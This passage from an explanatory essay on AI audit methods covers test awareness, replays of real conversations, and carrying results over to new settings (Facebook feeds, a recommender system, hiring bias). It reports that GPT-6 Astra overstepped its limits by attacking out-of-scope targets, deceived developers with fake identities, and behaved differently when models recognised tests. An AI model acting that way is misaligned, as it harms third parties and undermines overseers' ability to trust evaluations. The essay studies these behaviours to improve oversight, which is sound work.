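An invented example shows why this can be reasonable. A model mentions the test in 300 of 1,000 test runs and causes no harm in any of those. It causes harm in 7 of the other 700. The auditor wants to know how often it would have caused harm if it had never recognised the test. Even if the model behaved in those 700 runs exactly as it would have in real use, the auditor cannot tell from the data what it would have done in the other 300. The answer could be anywhere from 7 harmful runs (0.7%) to 307 (30.7%). If the model had mentioned the test in only 10 runs, with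 the same 7 harmful runs among the rest, the range would have been 0.7% to 1.7%.

A critic could call the upper end of the range far-fetched. If stated awareness has as little effect as Knecht and colleagues found, the 300 runs are probably informative, and the overall rate of 0.7% is a fair estimate. But this argument relies on a result from other models doing other tasks. The evaluator had good reason not to give a single verdict, but it could have published the range and the assumption needed to narrow it, which would have been more informative than saying nothing.

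### Tests built from real conversations

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by using material that doesn't look like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes anonymised conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Because it samples the conversations at random, the share of bad replies is a direct forecast of the rate in use. After release, it applies the same automatic grader to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

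The researchers first checked whether the replays looked like tests by having separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and label whether it came from an evaluation. They also searched the reasoning for explicit mentions of being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will monitor or grade the work. The alignment tests in the table were designed to provoke scheming or cheating.

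| Measure | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | at least 98.9% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates for the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real use. Some of the 5.38% came from real users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments, so zero isn't the right target for a realistic test.

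Fewer signs of test awareness don't guarantee more accurate results, so the forecasts matter more. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour over several releases. When the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories where comparison was possible, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

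For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favours that assumption. The replays gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own past conversations with users. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any large difference in the results had to come from the replay software and the tools it offered. Differences in the software and tools caused most of the largest errors. Without them,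 no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. A test that uses real conversations can therefore still mislead if its software and tools differ from those in real use.

This is a bigger problem for agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it copies of the original code and records of earlier responses. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a simpler simulation, it did so 11.6% of the time. This test used OpenAI employees' coding sessions, and other kinds of agent work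 may be harder to imitate.

Like ordinary tests, replays can't show much about very rare harms, and they don't include situations no user has yet created. Few ordinary chats give a model the means to blackmail anyone, so auditors testing for blackmail still have to invent a scenario.

Some invented scenarios are more convincing than others. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports on new scaffolding, the software that sets up and runs a scenario. When asked afterwards, models said that its scenarios were evaluations about as often as they said this of data from real use. They also showed less spontaneous awareness of being tested than with the original version of Petri, the auditing tool that the institute adapted. But an AI evaluator searched for versions of each conversation without signs of awareness, and the institute acknowledges that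 the search may sometimes have found versions where the evaluator missed the signs.

The other obstacle is that outside auditors usually don't have access to users' conversations, as OpenAI does. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. The public data is therefore useful for roughly comparing models, but an auditor deciding whether a rate is above a legal limit would need the private data.

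Another weakness is that the same automatic grader scored both the forecasts and the real conversations. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception in both, the two rates will agree and both will be too low. An auditor could have people read a random sample of conversations from each source, including ones the grader passed, to estimate how much the grader misses.

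## Do audit results carry over to other users and settings?

A model can do more harm in one company's product than in another's, even if it behaves the same in tests as in real use, because the users and their tasks differ. External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) separates two versions of the problem. Generalising takes a result from a sample to the population the sample came from, while transporting takes it to a different population. In the paper's example, a respiratory therapy was tested in a city's hospitals, and doctors want to use it in a rural region where people's ages and the air quality are different. Auditors often have to transport results too, because they test a model on one set of prompts and their readers want to know how it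 will affect a particular company's customers.

### Reweighting an effect

Suppose an auditor assigns test chats at random to a chatbot's old or new system prompt. The new prompt raises the rate of harmful replies by 2 percentage points in short chats and 12 points in long ones. In the test, 90% of the chats are short, so the average effect is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 points. A company now wants to use the chatbot for emotional support, where only 40% of chats are short. If the effect within each group stays the same, the average effect there will be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8 points. In general,

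effect in the new setting = Σ_g (effect in group g) × (share of group g in the new setting)

This resembles the adjustment by groups in the earlier chatbot example, except that the weights come from the new setting. The auditor needs an experiment only in the original setting, and needs to know only the mix of chats in the new one, which the company can count in its logs.

The variable used to group chats must not be a mediator, as chat length would be if the new prompt made the chatbot more talkative. It is safer to group chats by something already fixed when the prompt takes effect, such as the user's opening message.

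Reweighting can also make an estimate much less precise. Suppose the auditor tested each prompt on 900 short chats and 100 long ones, and the harm rate rose from 2% to 4% in short chats and from 10% to 22% in long ones. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is about 1.3 to 4.7 points in the test. For the new setting, it is about 2 to 14 points, because 60% of the weight now falls on only 100 long chats per prompt. If the auditor had known the company's mix in advance and made 600 of the 1,000 chats per prompt long, the interval would have been about 5.4 to 10.6 points.

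The formula fails if the settings differ in an unmeasured factor that alters the effect. Suppose the 12-point effect in long chats averages 20 points for lonely users and 4 points for everyone else, and half of the long chats in the test came from lonely users. If lonely users account for three quarters of long chats in the new setting, the effect in long chats there is 16 points and the overall effect is 10.4 instead of 8. The auditor can ignore differences that don't alter the effect, such as age if the company's users are older but respond to the prompt in the same way.

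Carrying results over to a new setting also fails if the test left out a group. An auditor who tested only short chats would know that short chats contribute 0.8 points in the new setting, but without data on longer chats, the total could be anywhere from −59.2 to 60.8 points.

Given a causal diagram that marks where the two settings differ, an auditor can use existing theory to determine whether an exact formula exists. Felekis and colleagues object that learning there is no formula isn't much help, and they propose calculating a range from an assumption about how far the settings differ. Their method covers whole causal models, but the idea also works in the simple example. If the effect in long chats could be up to 5 points higher or lower in the new setting, the overall effect is between 5 and 11 points. In their experiments, the range contained the true value when they allowed for a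 large enough difference, but an auditor has to choose that allowance without knowing the true difference.

A regulator may need only a range. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the proposed action would be justified at every value in the range. A rule that allowed an increase of up to 12 points would permit the new prompt, but a limit of 8 points would require more evidence.

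### Facebook's emergency changes

A study's results can also be hard to apply elsewhere if the system changed during the study. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and kept a control group on the usual algorithmic feed. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. The choice of feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes, and the researchers concluded in 2023 that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarization.

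In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithmic feed during Guess and colleagues' study. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which were temporary and meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the US presidential election. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% from 3 November. They argued that readers of the study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm reduces misinformation compared with a chronological feed.

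Most of what Meta did is still not public. In *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*, Jackson (2024) describes a leaked congressional memo he helped write, which covers 12 of the 63 changes. One group of measures demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Meta withdrew these measures in early December, before the study ended, and brought them back after the 6 January attack on the Capitol. According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and noted that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results.

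The emergency changes don't undermine the study's internal validity, which is whether it correctly measured the effect on its own participants at the time. Meta changed one of the two feeds, but random assignment still determined who got which, so the study identifies the effect of a chronological feed compared with the algorithm as Meta ran it during those weeks. Many readers wanted to know about Meta's usual algorithm. Reweighting the participants can't answer that, because none of them received the usual algorithm while the emergency changes were in force.

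By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for between a fifth and a half of the reported gap between the feeds. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed was 59. If the emergency changes reduced the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been 78 without them, or 22% below the chronological feed. If they reduced it only from 3 November, for 51 of the study's 91 days, it would have been 68, or 32% below. In both cases, the algorithmic feed would still have had a smaller share of untrustworthy content without the changes.

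The 24% figure is also less certain than the experimental result because it comes from comparing periods without a control group. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected it. They also defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues. A better check would compare the gap between the experiment's two feeds before 3 November with the gap afterwards. Random assignment keeps the two groups of users comparable in both periods, although the news also changed after the election.

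Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers often register their plans before a study, but platforms don't register major changes to their algorithms. A company that knows researchers are studying it could temporarily improve its algorithm to look better. A dated log of changes would let auditors check for this.

### When the system learns from the experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the platform's test of the campaign on a random 10% of its users. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender gave the reminder videos a higher score until it had shown the user one. During the campaign week, the treatment group used the app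 14.75% more in those hours than the control group did, and 2.18% more overall.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders were good entertainment. In their view, the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, so the reminders made their feeds more attractive. The recommender then learned from their responses and continued to show them similar videos. This would explain why night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign ended.

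The researchers inferred that the recommender had learned from users' responses by looking at later recommendations and viewing. Recommendations shifted towards subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign, such as games, and away from others, such as books. Live streams, which the campaign didn't alter, gained no viewers. These patterns are evidence against the reminders simply having made people fonder of the app, though Luo and colleagues can't rule that out. They also describe the effects as unusually large for a change to at most one of the roughly 400 videos that the app recommends to a user each day. The platform could test the explanation by preventing the recommender from learning from the responses of a random half of the treated users. If the later effect disappeared only in that half, learning would be the cause.

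An auditor who tested the reminders on a frozen copy of the recommender would have measured people's reaction to the videos but missed how the recommender adjusted to that reaction. An audit of a chatbot could miss a similar effect if the developer trains later versions on users' ratings.

A shared recommender also creates interference, where one person's treatment affects another's outcome. Tschantz and colleagues found interference between browsers running side by side. The video platform's recommender learns from everyone's behaviour, so the responses of treated users could change what the control group sees.

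Suppose a reminder raises a user's own night-time use by 6%, and the recommender would add another 4% by learning from other people's responses if everyone got the reminder. If only 10% of users get it, that learning adds about 0.4% in both the treated and untreated groups. The experiment then finds a difference of 6%, although a full launch would raise use by 10%. Luo and colleagues argue that their own estimates are too low for this reason, though probably not by much, because treated users supplied only a small part of the recommender's data.

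Interference can also make an effect look too large. If a new ranking tool helps some sellers take customers from others, an experiment will show that the tool raises sales, but giving it to every seller may not raise total sales.

Auditors often deal with interference by randomising whole groups, such as schools or teams, so that people who affect one another get the same treatment. This wouldn't be enough if every group used the same recommender. The platform would have to run two copies and train each only on the data from its own users.

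Content producers could respond to a full launch in ways that no small experiment would show. Kevin Munger objects that the Facebook experiments measured only effects on individual users, while media companies adapt what they produce to the metrics platforms give them. If Facebook gave everyone a chronological feed, publishers might post more often to stay at the top of it.

### Stating where a result applies

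*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives advice on trials that randomly assign access to AI and measure the effect on people's performance. Researchers should state which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems they expect the result to apply to, and what evidence they would need to extend it. Common weaknesses include short, artificial tasks and easily recruited participants. The guidelines treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration, not AI in general.

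The guidelines also recommend fixing the model version for the whole trial. This prevents the kind of problem that arose in the Facebook study, but the developer may have replaced that version by the time the results come out.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives a medical example of a well-defined scope. Software for detecting diabetic eye disease agreed closely with ophthalmologists about stored photographs of the retina, which is good evidence that it can detect the disease in such photographs. Whether a particular clinic should use it to decide which patients to refer also depends on the clinic's patients, the quality of its images and the information missing from a photograph. The paper recommends that regulators allow the use that the evidence supports and ask for tests in the clinic before allowing further uses.

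### Hiring with a realistic brief

For a language model, the setting includes everything else in the prompt. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), using models as recruiters. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate could remove differences between groups. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even when the model was told not to discriminate.

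An auditor who had used only the simple prompts could not have calculated this result by reweighting them, because the test included no realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks had more success with a white-box remedy, editing the models' activations to remove directions associated with race and gender. This kept the differences below 2.5% in every setting they tried.

The instruction to be selective could matter simply because of arithmetic. Suppose a model's scores for candidates follow a bell curve, and one group's scores are a tenth of a standard deviation higher because of their names.

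| Share of the other group interviewed | Share of the favoured group interviewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 points |

The bias in the scores is the same in every row, but its effect on interview decisions depends on the cut-off. The gap in interview rates is small when nearly everybody gets an interview. It is largest in percentage points when the cut-off is in the middle, and largest as a ratio when the employer is most selective. An auditor should therefore report the scores as well as the decisions, and use the employer's cut-off.

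Records of the tool's actual use reflect the employer's instructions and cut-off. To make an experiment as realistic, an auditor could ask the employer for its full prompt and run the paired applications through it.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in conditions that differed from ordinary use in several known ways. The model was given a security exercise inside a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against targets outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against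 accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

The 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often the released product attacks anybody. AISI tested the model before its release and switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. A real customer might have refused, but Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

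To estimate the rate in use, an auditor would need three quantities:

attacks per task = (share of tasks that offer such an opportunity) × (attack rate without classifiers) × (share of attacks that the classifiers miss)

AISI's test provides evidence only about how often the model attacks when it has the opportunity. If, to use invented numbers, one task in 1,000 offered the opportunity and the classifiers missed 1% of attacks, an attack rate of 29.2% would mean about three attacks getting past the classifiers per million tasks. Without classifiers, there would be 292. The attack rate therefore matters most for anyone running the model without OpenAI's safeguards.

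The comparison between models may carry over better than the rate. If the classifiers miss the same share of both models' attacks, Astra will still complete 4.6 times as many as Sol in similar tasks. But a more skilful attacker may also be better at getting past the classifiers. Skill probably explains part of the difference in the test too, because completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. In another test, published by AISI in December, both models had to break into a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol in none. Counting attempted attacks as well as completed ones would help to separate skill from willingness.

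OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results could be correct, because the effect of replacing Sol with Astra may depend on the task. Suppose serious misbehaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 ordinary tasks with Sol and 10 with Astra, and AISI's rates apply to tasks like the ones it tested. Astra would then misbehave more often overall if more than about one in 2,300 tasks were like AISI's. A company that uses Astra to write ordinary business software and one that uses it to test security could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the two studies.

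Evidence from outside simulations is limited. OpenAI describes an earlier AISI exercise in which agents had live internet access but permission to attack only simulated networks. The review identified 19 incidents, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. These incidents make it harder to dismiss such behaviour as a quirk of simulations, but they aren't evidence about Astra. AISI concludes that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

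The test on the company network raises similar questions about whether a capability result carries over to other settings. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. For both reasons, a real company would be harder to attack than the test suggests. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the network may have been more secure than many real ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

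AISI could learn more about the released product by repeating the September simulation with the classifiers on and having a simulated customer refuse permission in a random half of the runs. The first change would show how many attacks the classifiers stop, and the second would show whether Astra complies when permission is refused. AISI would still need OpenAI's usage records to estimate how often customers' tasks offer an opportunity for an attack.
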